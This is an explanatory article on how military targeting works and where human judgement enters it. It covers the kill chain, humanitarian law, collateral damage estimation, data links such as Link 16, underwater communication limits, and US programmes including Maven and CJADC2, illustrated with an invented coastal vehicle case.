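# Human judgement in military targeting when software links sensors to weapons across air, sea, undersea and land

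## How targeting works and where human judgement enters it

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, match a weapon to it and check the result. Machines have long supplied the raw material, radar returns and photographs above all, but people used to do the joining up: an analyst studied the picture and rang an operations room, and an officer there went looking for an aircraft. Software now does much of that. One program can propose a target from a drone's video, another can suggest which aircraft, ship, submarine or ground battery should strike it, and the order can reach the crew as data. (Soldiers call the settings in which all these machines operate *domains*: air, sea surface, underwater, land, space and cyberspace.)

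Human judgement here means a person's own assessment of whether a target is what others say it is, and whether attacking it is lawful and right. US commanders promise to keep it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes a March 2026 post by Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper added that AI tools can turn work that took hours, sometimes days, into seconds. Both statements can be true, but how much judgement a final decision contains depends on what the person knows when making it and how much other people or software have already settled.

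### From network-centric warfare to CJADC2

The idea of linking sensors to weapons is older than the current software. In 1996 Admiral William Owens described a "system of systems" joining intelligence sensors, command posts and precision weapons, and in 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka made the term *network-centric warfare* widely known through an article in the US Naval Institute's magazine. In theory, a well-connected force would share a better picture of the battlefield, and its units could coordinate among themselves without waiting for orders from above. Some of the gain in speed was real. Vice President Dick Cheney said after the 2003 invasion of Iraq that planners in the 1991 Gulf War had usually needed up to two days to photograph a target, confirm its coordinates, plan the mission and get it to a bomber crew. By 2003 they were emailing pictures and coordinates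 to aircraft already in flight, though any errors in the coordinates would arrive just as quickly.

Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2, is the Pentagon's attempt to link sensors to weapons across every service and domain. In its first demonstration, held in Florida in December 2019, Air Force and Navy aircraft, a destroyer, an Army radar and a mobile artillery system shared data in real time to counter simulated cruise missiles. JADC2 is closer to a shared ambition than a product, and each service pursues it through its own programme: Project Convergence in the Army, Project Overmatch in the Navy and the Advanced Battle Management System in the Air Force. The Pentagon later added "Combined" to the name to reflect the inclusion of allies, so the current abbreviation is CJADC2.

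### A vehicle near a coast

An invented case will serve from here on. Its numbers are illustrative.

An unarmed drone is flying along a hostile coast. Its camera shows a long vehicle under netting, 300 metres from a cluster of houses, and recognition software rates it an 80 per cent match for a mobile launcher of anti-ship missiles. It could also be a lorry carrying pipes. If it is a launcher, its crew could fire or drive away within 20 minutes. Four units could try to hit it first: a rocket battery on land (4 minutes from order to impact), a fighter aircraft (8 minutes), a ship with a cruise missile (10 minutes) and a submarine (30 minutes, most of it spent getting the order to the boat). Their warheads differ in size, and three of the four crews cannot see the vehicle for themselves.

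### The kill chain

Officers use the term *kill chain* for the sequence from first detecting a target to checking the damage. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

In the *find* step, the camera picks up the vehicle and somebody decides whether to examine it further. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for all the US services, gives staff several options. They can discard the object, enter it on the no-strike list (things that forces must not attack), pass it to planners for another day, keep looking, or continue targeting it now. The commander has already exercised judgement by setting the priorities that sent the drone to this stretch of coast and determined what its crew would look for.

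To *fix* the target, staff turn more sensors on it. They want a position precise enough for a weapon, an estimate of how long the target will stay vulnerable, and above all a *positive identification*. The U.S. Air Force divides identification into levels, starting with whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, then its type of platform and, "when possible", its intent. A good camera might settle the vehicle's type, but intent is much harder to establish. A target's function, unlike its appearance, mostly cannot be observed directly, and the Air Force concedes that conclusions about it can involve a good deal of speculation.

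*Track* means keeping a continuous record of where the object goes. If the vehicle drives under a bridge and a vehicle comes out the other side, the two may not be the same, so staff may have to fix the first one again, and perhaps find it again.

Most of the deciding happens in the *target* step. Staff check the target against the law, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, which are the government's directives on when and how its forces may fight. They choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and ask for approval. The Air Force warns that this can be the longest of the six steps. In the *engage* step, the order goes out, and the crew must receive and understand it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want identification to continue throughout the engagement in case something changes. Last, staff *assess* whether the weapon hit, what it did and whether to strike again. NATO (2016)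 adds a step called "exploit" to this chain.

An armed drone can do nearly all of this alone, with a much shorter approval process. In the coastal case, the analyst who has watched the vehicle longest is not part of the crew that will destroy it. The analyst and crew are probably in different services, and they share only the information the network carries between them.

### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

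*Deliberate* targeting handles targets that planners know about early enough to include in a plan, while *dynamic* targeting handles those that appear or change too late for that. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a bridge can become an urgent target in an afternoon if enemy troops reach it early. The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles.

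Deliberate targeting is slow. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a 72-hour cycle for air strikes, in which staff match targets to weapons, weapons to aircraft, and aircraft to crews, tankers and escorts. Even when everything works, three or four days pass between headquarters issuing its guidance and a bomb landing. One of them saw this delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

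The vehicle on the coast will not stay there for three days. Dynamic targeting can finish in minutes, but only for a small number of targets, because commanders hold back only a few aircraft for it. On paper the steps are the same in substance, with staff running more of them in parallel. In practice, according to the Air Force, staff give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, and use weapons that are close by instead of ones that suit the target. This raises the risk that the attack will fail, harm civilians or hurt friendly troops.

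As a remedy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend coordinating and deciding as much as possible in advance. This is sensible, but it moves judgement to a time when nobody has seen the vehicle. Whoever wrote down last week that launchers come first, and how much risk to civilians is acceptable to hit one, has already made a good part of today's decision.

### Who does what

Titles vary between countries and services, and a real operations centre has many more people than those described here, but the division of labour is fairly stable. An intelligence analyst judges what the vehicle is. A targeting officer works out what effect the force wants on it and which weapon would produce that effect. A military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but a commander makes the decision. The weapon's operator, a pilot or a missile crew, carries out the decision and shares responsibility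 for keeping within the rules of engagement.

"Commander" covers a wide range of ranks. The US Air Force wants the authority to approve a strike to rest with the command post that has the best information and direct communication with the aircrew. The air commander may therefore delegate it to the chief of combat operations or to the aircrew, with criteria that the crew must meet before releasing a weapon. When a strike seems likely to do more civilian harm than set thresholds allow, US procedure refers the decision up to the Secretary of Defense or the President, who will know much more about the politics than about the target's physical details.

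### Three legal duties

People make these judgements to meet their duties under international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as this law's guardian, says the rules on the conduct of hostilities are mainly in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and, in parallel, in customary law, which covers civil wars as well as wars between states.

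The first rule is distinction, which requires attackers to tell military targets from civilian people and objects and to aim only at the military ones. Queguiner, writing in the Red Cross's law journal, treats this as the basic rule. For the vehicle, attackers must determine whether it is a launcher or a lorry carrying pipes.

The rule of proportionality applies even if the vehicle is a launcher. The attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attackers anticipate. No formula can compare harm to people in nearby houses with saving ships from missiles, so someone has to weigh the two.

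Attackers must also take feasible precautions by verifying the target, choosing means that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the facts change. The CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a page in a legal handbook from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, adds that attackers must take more care when the risk to civilians is higher. Flying the drone round for a second angle might take 2 of the 20 minutes, which is probably feasible if the rocket battery is ready but probably not if only the submarine is free. Queguiner reads the rules' flexible wording as an admission that mistakes will happen, but argues that they still set clear standards of conduct.

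### The collateral damage estimate

Commanders weigh civilian harm with the help of a *collateral damage estimate*, a forecast of what a particular weapon, aimed at a particular point, will do to nearby civilians and civilian property. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the US method in five levels. Roughly, the analyst takes from a table the radius within which the weapon could do harm, draws it around the aimpoint and looks for civilian objects inside. If there are any, the analyst moves up a level and refines the inputs to reflect the specific warhead, fuse and type of building. Only the fifth level produces a casualty figure, using data on how many people are likely to be there.

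Planners can lower the estimate, but the methods involve trade-offs. A warhead that bursts in the air does less damage to buildings but is more dangerous to people outdoors. One that buries itself before exploding throws fewer fragments but more debris.

The current edition dates from July 2024, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026). The course takes five days, and analysts must score at least 80 per cent on each of two exams to qualify. They are introduced to the automated version of the tool only after the exams, in a one-hour session that does not count towards qualification.

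The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders not to mistake the method's values for ground truth. They call the estimates "perishable" because conditions change, and this one would be out of date if a family walked home to one of the houses. They also note that positive identification is not primarily the estimating analyst's job. The analyst assesses the target's surroundings and largely takes the target's identity as given, so a low number for the vehicle on the coast is no evidence that it is a launcher. CICDE (2014), the French forces' joint doctrine centre, likewise tells readers to treat the estimate as a decision aid rather than a restrictive framework.

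Whether commanders should ever be bound by a casualty threshold is disputed. The 2015 method let political leaders set a cut-off, above which a strike counted as "high" and needed approval from higher up. The Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reported, and defends its estimation process as rigorous. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected that without a value of this kind, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths they would accept. The Joint Chiefs' 2018 manual rules out deciding a strike by a numerical process alone. That is compatible with Holewinski's point, since a threshold can prompt that discussion without determining whether the strike goes ahead.

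### Support, autonomy and the power to say no

Software can play two roles in targeting. A *decision-support system* provides information or recommendations while a person formally decides. An *autonomous weapon*, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

Decision support is a broad category, in which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco include gathering and connecting data, generating options for each user, and automating the steps that carry out a decision. Maven, the US military's main platform of this kind, passes target data and fire orders to artillery units "upon human approval". A system can therefore do nearly everything except approve and still count as decision support, which makes the human approval very important. Autonomous engagement was already possible in the 1980s, when the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems could engage incoming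 missiles and aircraft automatically if their operators switched them to do so. The same equipment can therefore support decisions or engage autonomously, depending on how its crew has set it.

Requiring a person to approve a strike also differs from only allowing them to stop it, because the outcome is different if they do nothing. Suppose the officer watching the coast takes a phone call and loses 3 minutes. If the strike needs approval, it is delayed, and a launcher may escape. If the officer has only a veto, the strike goes ahead and may kill a lorry driver.

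Requiring human approval does not guarantee that the person approving exercises much judgement. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through by Airwars, a campaign group that monitors civilian harm, an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence behind a software rating that marks a man as an enemy fighter. The analyst runs short of time after checking some of the evidence and confirms the rating without reviewing the rest, which still satisfies the rule that a human must approve. Because the story is fictional, it cannot show how often this happens.

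## How aircraft, ships, submarines and ground units are connected

Whoever approves a strike on the vehicle near the coast will probably see it only through a network. The drone's camera produces continuous video, but a fighter pilot 100 kilometres away may have only a symbol on a map to judge it by, and a submarine captain only a few lines of text.

Engineers describe these connections in layers. *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, lists four in the Army's new battlefield network. The *transport* layer moves data between users, mostly by radio and satellite. The *infrastructure* layer is the computers and storage, the *data* layer is a common source of information, and the *applications* layer is the maps and tools that people use. Older military links combine the radio, its timing and its list of permitted messages in one package, and connecting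 two such packages requires a system to translate between them.

### Radio, satellite and cable

Most aircraft and warships exchange data using radio waves that travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their range. As a rule of thumb, two antennas at heights of *a* and *b* metres can reach each other across about 4.1 × (√a + √b) kilometres. Two ships with antennas 25 metres up can therefore connect across about 41 kilometres, while a drone at 5,000 metres can reach either ship from about 310 kilometres away.

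Sending a signal further takes a relay, either another aircraft or a satellite. Many communications satellites sit 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal needs about a quarter of a second to go up and come down. That delay hardly matters for a strike order, but it can matter when steering a missile in its last seconds of flight. Cable carries far more data and an enemy cannot jam it from a distance, but it suits headquarters and seabed sensors better than anything that moves.

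### Link 16

Link 16 is the main data link that NATO's aircraft and warships share. Its development began in the 1970s, and US forces started using it in the mid-to-late 1980s, according to *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014), a guide from Northrop Grumman, which sells such equipment.

Participants take turns transmitting. Each second contains 128 time slots of 7.8125 milliseconds, and planners decide before the operation which units transmit and which listen in each slot. While transmitting, a radio changes frequency every 13 microseconds, jumping among 51 frequencies in a pattern that depends on a secret key. A jammer therefore has to guess the pattern or transmit noise across the whole band. No station runs the network. One unit supplies the clock that others need to join, but if it drops out, the rest can continue for hours, though their timing and navigation get worse.

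The weak point is capacity. A slot carries 3, 6 or 12 data words of 70 bits each, depending on how tightly the terminal packs them. At best, then, one net moves

12 words × 70 bits × 128 slots = 107,520 bits a second.

A 1-megabyte photograph (8 million bits) would take 74 seconds to send if no other unit transmitted. With a tenth of the slots it would take more than 12 minutes, and the launcher's crew may drive off within 20. Planners can run several nets at once on different frequency-hopping patterns, usually no more than three to six, but these still cannot carry live video from every drone. The drone's operators instead send a track, which gives the object's position, its movement and what they think it is.

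### What fits in a message

A Link 16 message has fixed fields. A five-bit label and a three-bit sublabel give its type, which allows 256 types, many of them still unused. Type J3.5 reports something on land, J3.2 something in the air and J3.4 something under water. J13.2 reports an aircraft's fuel and weapons, and J12.0 assigns it a mission or a target.

The drone's analyst has an 80 per cent match and a view of some netting, but worries that the object might be pipes. The identity box takes only one value from a short list that includes *unknown*, *suspect* and *hostile*. Whoever fills it in has to choose one, and the pilot receives that value without the details of the analyst's doubt.

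The fixed message format still has advantages. Any Link 16 computer can read it immediately, and coordinates sent as data can't be misheard. During the Battle of Britain, radar operators passed on their plots by voice, which Northrop Grumman describes as difficult and slow. Link 16 also has a message, J7.0, that lets a unit report that it identifies an object differently from another unit, and another, J7.2, for when one object has acquired two track numbers. The link carries voice too, so a pilot can ask the analyst about any doubts if the analyst is on the net and there is time.

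### Translating between links

Link 16 is one of many military data links. F-22 fighters exchange data with each other over a private link, and other stealth aircraft use a different one. Both are designed to be hard for an enemy to detect. The older Link 11 uses a single frequency and fails if its control station fails. Link 22, a NATO system, reaches beyond the horizon and includes submarines. Some ground forces use a different family of messages.

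A *gateway* is a computer that joins two or more data links. It decodes an incoming message, copies each field into its nearest equivalent in the other format, gives the track a number valid on the second network, and transmits it again. Because Link 16 describes objects in finer detail than Link 11, some detail is lost when a track crosses to the older link. A simpler kind of translation leaves the message unchanged and alters only how it is packaged for transmission, so that Link 16 data can travel over satellites or internet-style networks.

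Gateways can pass data between different links, at least in trials. In a September 2016 test, a ground station relayed targeting data from an F-35's private link to the Navy's Aegis combat system, which used it to launch a missile. But a gateway can bring back the single point of failure that Link 16's designers had removed. If it fails, everyone on the far side loses the shared picture at once. A track that returns through a second gateway can also look like a second vehicle.

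### Firing on another ship's radar

The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), designed for air and missile defence, goes further than Link 16 because it shares radar measurements as well as operators' conclusions. An anti-ship missile flying 5 metres above the sea stays below the horizon of a radar mounted at 25 metres until it is about 30 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, it arrives 100 seconds later. A radar aircraft at 8,000 metres could have it in view from more than 370 kilometres away.

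The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) sends the raw measurements from each ship and aircraft to all the others over a fast line-of-sight network, according to the U.S. Navy budget document *Cooperative Engagement*. Every unit's processor then combines them into the same composite track. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), by the system's developers at Johns Hopkins University, explains that this helps when a single radar loses an object for a while. Without CEC, the radar's computer has to *coast* the track, moving the symbol along an estimated path, and may then attach it to the wrong object. With CEC, measurements from another ship's radar keep the track updated.

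The composite track is accurate enough to guide a missile. The firing ship can use it to point its own radar at the target, or it can fire at a target its own radar never detects. *Mountain Top* (1997) reports on the trials that tested this against targets beyond the horizon, with the Navy and then the Army taking part. It also sets out a plan for networked aircraft to guide missiles fired by ships and ground batteries. Allies have since run similar tests. In a 2022 test, the Japanese destroyer *Maya* tracked a ballistic missile and its sister ship *Haguro* shot it down.

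The captain who fires this way relies entirely on other people's sensors. For missile defence that is probably worthwhile, because the captain would otherwise have 100 seconds and one radar, and an object crossing the sea at wave height and 300 metres a second is easy to recognise as a missile. But the captain loses independent confirmation. If five ships display the same composite track, their agreement doesn't confirm the target's identity, because any error in the track will appear on all five. The vehicle on the coast is a harder case, because its position and speed do little to distinguish a launcher from a lorry.

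### One map instead of nine screens

Links such as these bring data into a headquarters, where someone has to combine it. In many US operations centres, analysts still do this by reading from several screens and typing the contents into another system, which the military calls *swivel-chair* work (GAO, *Defense Command and Control*, 2025). Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

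The Maven Smart System puts the feeds on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the version used by US forces in the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The Pentagon's digital and AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that getting from detection to strike used to involve eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

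This mostly helps human judgement. An officer at a Maven screen may be able to open the drone's video and look at the netting, which a pilot with only a Link 16 symbol cannot do. But the map is only as current as its sources, and the data is less unified than it looks on the screen. Officials in the Pentagon's digital office told GAO that the department will never have a single data repository, or a single layer joining the existing ones. They now aim to connect the separate repositories and leave each where it is.

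### The programmes and their auditors in 2026

CJADC2, the Pentagon's overall effort to connect these forces, began in 2019 with the slogan of connecting every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. A requirements document from October 2024 replaced it with a list of 12 functions, including tracking targets across domains and generating courses of action. The list also includes managing authorities such as rules of engagement, so the network should carry permissions as well as data.

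For its April 2025 audit, GAO spoke to all 11 US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations, and several could not explain how their own projects contributed to CJADC2. GAO also found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding the spending or measuring progress, and that units that had solved a problem had no regular way to tell others. The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and part of the third.

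GAO did find results in some parts of the military. US Central Command said techniques from one series of experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day in one operation, and its officials believe AI tools could bring that to 5,000. Averaged over 24 hours, that would be a change from one target every 26 minutes to one every 17 seconds. These figures measure volume, so a faster network could raise them without making target identification more accurate.

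The three service programmes, and a joint one for the Pacific, are at different stages:

- **Army.** Project Convergence is a series of large experiments. The latest, Capstone 6, took place at Fort Irwin in California in July 2026 and tested the Army's Next Generation Command and Control network with a full division.
- **Navy.** Project Overmatch is building a common network architecture to keep widely scattered ships in contact.
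- **Air Force.** The Advanced Battle Management System has become part of a larger Department of the Air Force Battle Network, which also covers the Space Force.
- **Indo-Pacific Command.** The Joint Fires Network gives commanders a shared picture of targets and tools for planning strikes across services and allies. It started as a prototype and was becoming a permanent programme when GAO reported in 2025.

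The Army's network has had the most recent public scrutiny. In August 2026 GAO found that the Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but has no schedule showing which unit gets what in which year and no estimate of the lifetime cost. Identified costs up to fiscal 2026 were about $3.3 billion. The Army's testers were pleased with an early 2026 trial in which data moved between US services and foreign partners, but the network was mostly working during that trial. The testers noted that nobody had stressed the transport layer to its full capacity, and they left simulated jamming and outages of the link between the data layer and the cloud for later events.

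The Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 for Maven and the Joint Fires Network together, according to CSIS. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) puts the budget line that pays for Maven licences and related work at about $103 million in fiscal 2025, $240 million in 2026 and over $2 billion in 2027, with more than $1.9 billion planned for each of the four years after that. Part of the increase is due to Maven becoming a formal long-term programme in March 2026. Spending on CJADC2 as a whole has grown much less steeply, because the Pentagon had already requested over $1.4 billion for it in fiscal 2025. The request of over $2 billion for 2027 includes $60 million for a browser-based command centre for users with poor connections, which suggests that the Pentagon expects there to be many such users.

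Britain's *digital targeting web* is the same idea on a smaller scale. The Ministry of Defence announced in 2025 that it would put more than £1 billion into the web and deliver it in 2027. In the ministry's example, a ship or a satellite identifies a target, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation disables it. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. It also maintains common standards, called Federated Mission Networking, so that members can connect their national systems for an operation.

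China's counterpart is called *multi-domain precision warfare*. The Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power describes it as using networks, big data and AI to find weak points in US forces and strike them from several domains at once. In 2024 China set up an Information Support Force to run its military networks. Outsiders know much more about the doctrine than about how well it works, because China publishes nothing like GAO's audits.

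### Under water

All of the links above depend on radio at some point, and seawater absorbs radio waves. Only very low frequencies get through, according to *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (Furgolle, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri. Signals between 3 and 30 kilohertz penetrate a few tens of metres, and those between 3 and 300 hertz go deeper. The antennas for such frequencies are several kilometres to several thousand kilometres long, so a shore station can transmit to a submarine, but the submarine cannot reply on the same frequencies. Frequencies this low also carry very little data, enough for a short order but far too little for a picture. Lasers do little better over any significant distance, because water absorbs and scatters light.

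That leaves sound, which travels a long way in water but slowly, at about 1,500 metres a second. Suppose a seabed sensor hears something and reports it to a ship 30 kilometres away:

30,000 m ÷ 1,500 m/s = 20 seconds.

A question and its answer take 40 seconds, where radio in air would need a fifth of a millisecond. The data rate is a worse problem. If the link manages 1 kilobit a second, then for a 1-megabyte image

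8,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000 bits/s = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2 hours and 13 minutes. A submarine moving at a quiet 5 knots would be more than 20 kilometres away by then. And the link will not hold steady for all that time. Sound bends as temperature, salinity and pressure change with depth, so a receiver can sit in a patch that the signal misses, and echoes from the surface and the seabed overlap with the original.

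A short report of three Link 16 words (210 bits) takes a fifth of a second to send and arrives 20 seconds later. An underwater sensor can therefore report "probable submarine, bearing 040" quite quickly, but it cannot send the recording that would let someone else check. What made the noise has to be judged where the sensor is, by a trained sonar operator on a submarine or by software on a drone. Furgolle notes that object recognition under water still lags behind its equivalents on land and in the air. Because the approver cannot check the recording, they depend on the software more under water than in those other settings.

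A submarine can communicate by radio if it raises a mast, tows an antenna at shallow depth or releases a buoy. Each method puts something near the surface, where an enemy may find it, and a radio reply can give away the boat's position. Crews therefore tend to listen at intervals and transmit little. This is why the submarine in the coastal example is the slowest of the four units, and why its captain cannot easily question an order. If a family returns to one of the houses after the boat has gone deep again, there may be no way to tell the crew, although attackers are legally expected to call off a strike when the facts change.

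Fixed sensors and underwater drones usually send their data through a relay at the surface. This is a buoy or an uncrewed boat with an acoustic receiver hanging in the water and a radio or satellite antenna above it. Sound then has to carry the data only as far as the relay. Over a kilometre or two, an acoustic link may carry 20 kilobits a second, which cuts the time to send the 1-megabyte image to under 7 minutes. A boat can hold its position, while a buoy drifts. Either one can give away the sensor's location, though, since an opponent who sees a boat loitering for a week can guess what lies beneath it. A cable to shore needs no radio and can carry full recordings, but only from places where someone has laid one.

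Under Atlantic Bastion, a British programme announced in 2025, the Royal Navy wants to find Russian submarines in the North Atlantic using a network of underwater sensors and uncrewed vessels, working with frigates and patrol aircraft. AI would help sort the acoustic data. The Ministry of Defence intends to connect the network to the digital targeting web. The surface and air parts can use ordinary data links, but the underwater parts are subject to the transmission limits calculated above. People ashore will therefore see many contacts labelled by software and, at least at first, few of the sounds on which those labels are based.

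Common standards are advancing faster than underwater communication. NATO has a standard for giving underwater drones tasks and receiving their reports, and has revised it substantially after trials in the Baltic and at its annual exercises for uncrewed vessels. According to Furgolle, fully autonomous operation is still at an embryonic stage, and most of today's underwater drones are remotely operated or supervised. Supervision requires a communications link, which is hard to maintain underwater. One response is to build weapons that can act after losing contact, which a later section discusses.

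### Where the connection breaks

When jamming or a fault stops the updates, a display may keep moving an object's symbol along its predicted path, so an operator may not notice that the link has failed. This is called coasting the track. If updates on a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour stop for 2 minutes, its symbol may continue down the road while the vehicle itself could be anywhere within about 1.7 kilometres of its last reported position.

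Degraded data links can make it harder for a crew to recognise friendly aircraft. On 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18F and narrowly missed another. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Both crew members of the downed jet survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation, reports that Link 16 had suffered regular outages for weeks. The system that identifies friendly aircraft by radio had also been failing, and the strike group had done almost nothing about it. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that Link 16 was dropping in and out at the time, that the cruiser's own radar had limits and that the radar aircraft supporting it had problems too. The ships had spent hours fighting off drones and cruise missiles, and many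 friendly jets were returning.

In its public summary, the U.S. Navy instead emphasizes too little training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, crew members not challenging one another firmly enough, and poor cohesion. The two accounts are compatible. Failing equipment removed the "friend" labels from some aircraft, and a crew that had trained more with those aircraft would have been more likely to ask why the labels were missing. A missing label means only that information is absent, but tired people expecting missiles can mistake it for evidence of an enemy.

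Incompatible databases cause failures that are harder to notice. Military and intelligence agencies keep data to different standards, so facts move between their databases by hand, late, or not at all. Retyping introduces errors, but a missing fact is worse because nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. An unconnected database contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which a later section discusses.

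Secrecy rules are meant to block some connections. Much targeting data carries the US marking NOFORN, which bars all foreigners from seeing it, and officials told GAO that such markings are hard to remove even when they were too strict to begin with. One database critical to cooperation between Australia, Britain and the United States is marked NOFORN. Even if the United States shares data with both Australia and Japan, those two countries cannot use the same network unless they also have an agreement with each other.

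The Pentagon Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025) found that US forces still share secrets with allies through many separate two-country networks. The planned replacement would attach access rules to each piece of data, so that all allies could use one network and each see only what it is allowed to see. That depends on everyone labelling data in the same way, and in July 2025 the Pentagon had no standard for the labels. Maven has a tool that uses a language model to help staff look up disclosure policy and send out releasable material, which may get that material to allies sooner.

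Suppose the submarine off the coast is British, and a US intercept suggests that the man beside the vehicle works for a pipeline company. If the intercept is marked NOFORN, meaning it can't be shared with foreign nationals, the captain may receive only a track marked *hostile*, a position and an order. A captain who knows that headquarters is withholding something can ask for it. But a shared display may omit records the viewer isn't cleared to see, so the captain may not know there is anything to ask for.

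## How software turns sensor data into proposed targets

One program picks the vehicle near the coast out of the drone's video, and another works out whether a radar report from the same road concerns the same vehicle. Others identify its type, look it up in older intelligence and add it to a list of proposed targets. That last step is *target nomination*, which means proposing an object or place for attack. It has to happen before anyone can approve a strike.

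### Finding the vehicle in the video

The military calls software that does the first step *automatic target recognition*. The versions of the 1980s and 1990s brought modest gains but failed easily when the weather, light or terrain changed, according to *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026). Shelby Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite and aerial imagery for the US government.

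Current programs learn from examples. People draw boxes around launchers, lorries and houses in many pictures and label each box, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its own boxes and labels closely match theirs. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a 2026 review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Pierson adds that pictures of non-targets often matter as much as pictures of targets. If the training set has plenty of launchers under netting but no pipe lorries under netting, the program will probably label the vehicle on the coast a launcher.

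The program draws a box around each object and gives it a label and a score. The 80 per cent match on the coast is one of these scores, and it measures how strongly the picture resembles the launchers in the training set. Engineers can adjust the scores so that 80 per cent of labels with that score are correct in their tests, but the chance that this vehicle, on this coast, is a launcher may still not be 80 per cent, as the arithmetic further down shows.

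Early programs checked each frame of video separately, so they could find an object in one frame and lose it in the next. In Somalia, where the US military first tried its algorithms in the field, this made the markings on objects blink on and off, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The analysts soon stopped using the program. The shape of the markings also mattered, because a solid blob, unlike a box, can hide a weapon on a person's shoulder.

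Software can also flag an object without recognising it. In *change detection*, it compares a new image with an earlier one and marks the differences. If netting has appeared since the earlier image, the program will flag it without any information about what is underneath.

### Deciding which reports belong together

*Data fusion* combines reports from several sensors into one picture. To do this, the software has to decide which reports concern the same object. Suppose the drone's camera typically misplaces a vehicle by 30 metres and a distant radar by 50. If the two errors are independent, the typical gap between two reports of one vehicle is

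√(30² + 50²) ≈ 58 metres.

Engineers might therefore let the software join any two reports less than three times that distance apart, or about 175 metres. A tractor 100 metres from the netting is within that limit, and if the software joins its radar report to the camera's picture, the display will show a launcher driving along the road. If the software fails to join two reports of the same vehicle, the display will show two launchers.

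Speed, direction and timing help settle such cases. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, gives the example of a radar reading of 45 miles an hour and a camera reading of 38. Both readings probably come from the same vehicle, measured with different delays and from different angles. In older systems, engineers had to write a rule for each pair of sensors to handle these differences.

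After the software merges the sensors' readings, an operator may see only one symbol with one speed. This makes the map readable but removes any sign that the sensors disagreed, and a careful analyst might have wanted to investigate that disagreement.

### A type, a file and a place on the list

The software next classifies the object. General analysis often only requires knowing that something is a tank, but Pierson points out that targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian models, because the difference can have legal and political consequences. Making such fine distinctions requires good training images, which are hard to get and go out of date as an enemy modifies or disguises its equipment. On the coast, it is easy to label something a "large vehicle" but hard to identify it as an anti-ship missile launcher.

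The software can then compare the track with stored intelligence, such as known military sites, earlier movements, intercepted messages and the no-strike list. A file might show that launchers used this road last spring, which would make the vehicle more suspicious, or that a company is laying a pipeline there, which would suggest a civilian purpose. The result depends on which files the system can access and when they were last updated.

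Finally, an analyst or the software puts the object on a list of proposed targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that US commanders could have the Maven system generate lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. (It also ranks the weapons that might be used, which the next section covers.)

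### Maven

Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, approved Project Maven in April 2017. Its public purpose was only to search drone video for objects. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that, at the time, five people might watch one screen all day and still miss a lot. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, that the demonstration that persuaded Work cost $120,000 and put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared.

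The special operations troops in Somalia who received the first algorithms disconnected them. A contractor later worked with the troops to make the software more useful, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. After its employees protested, Google, an early supplier, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract. Palantir then built the map-based platform that became the Maven Smart System.

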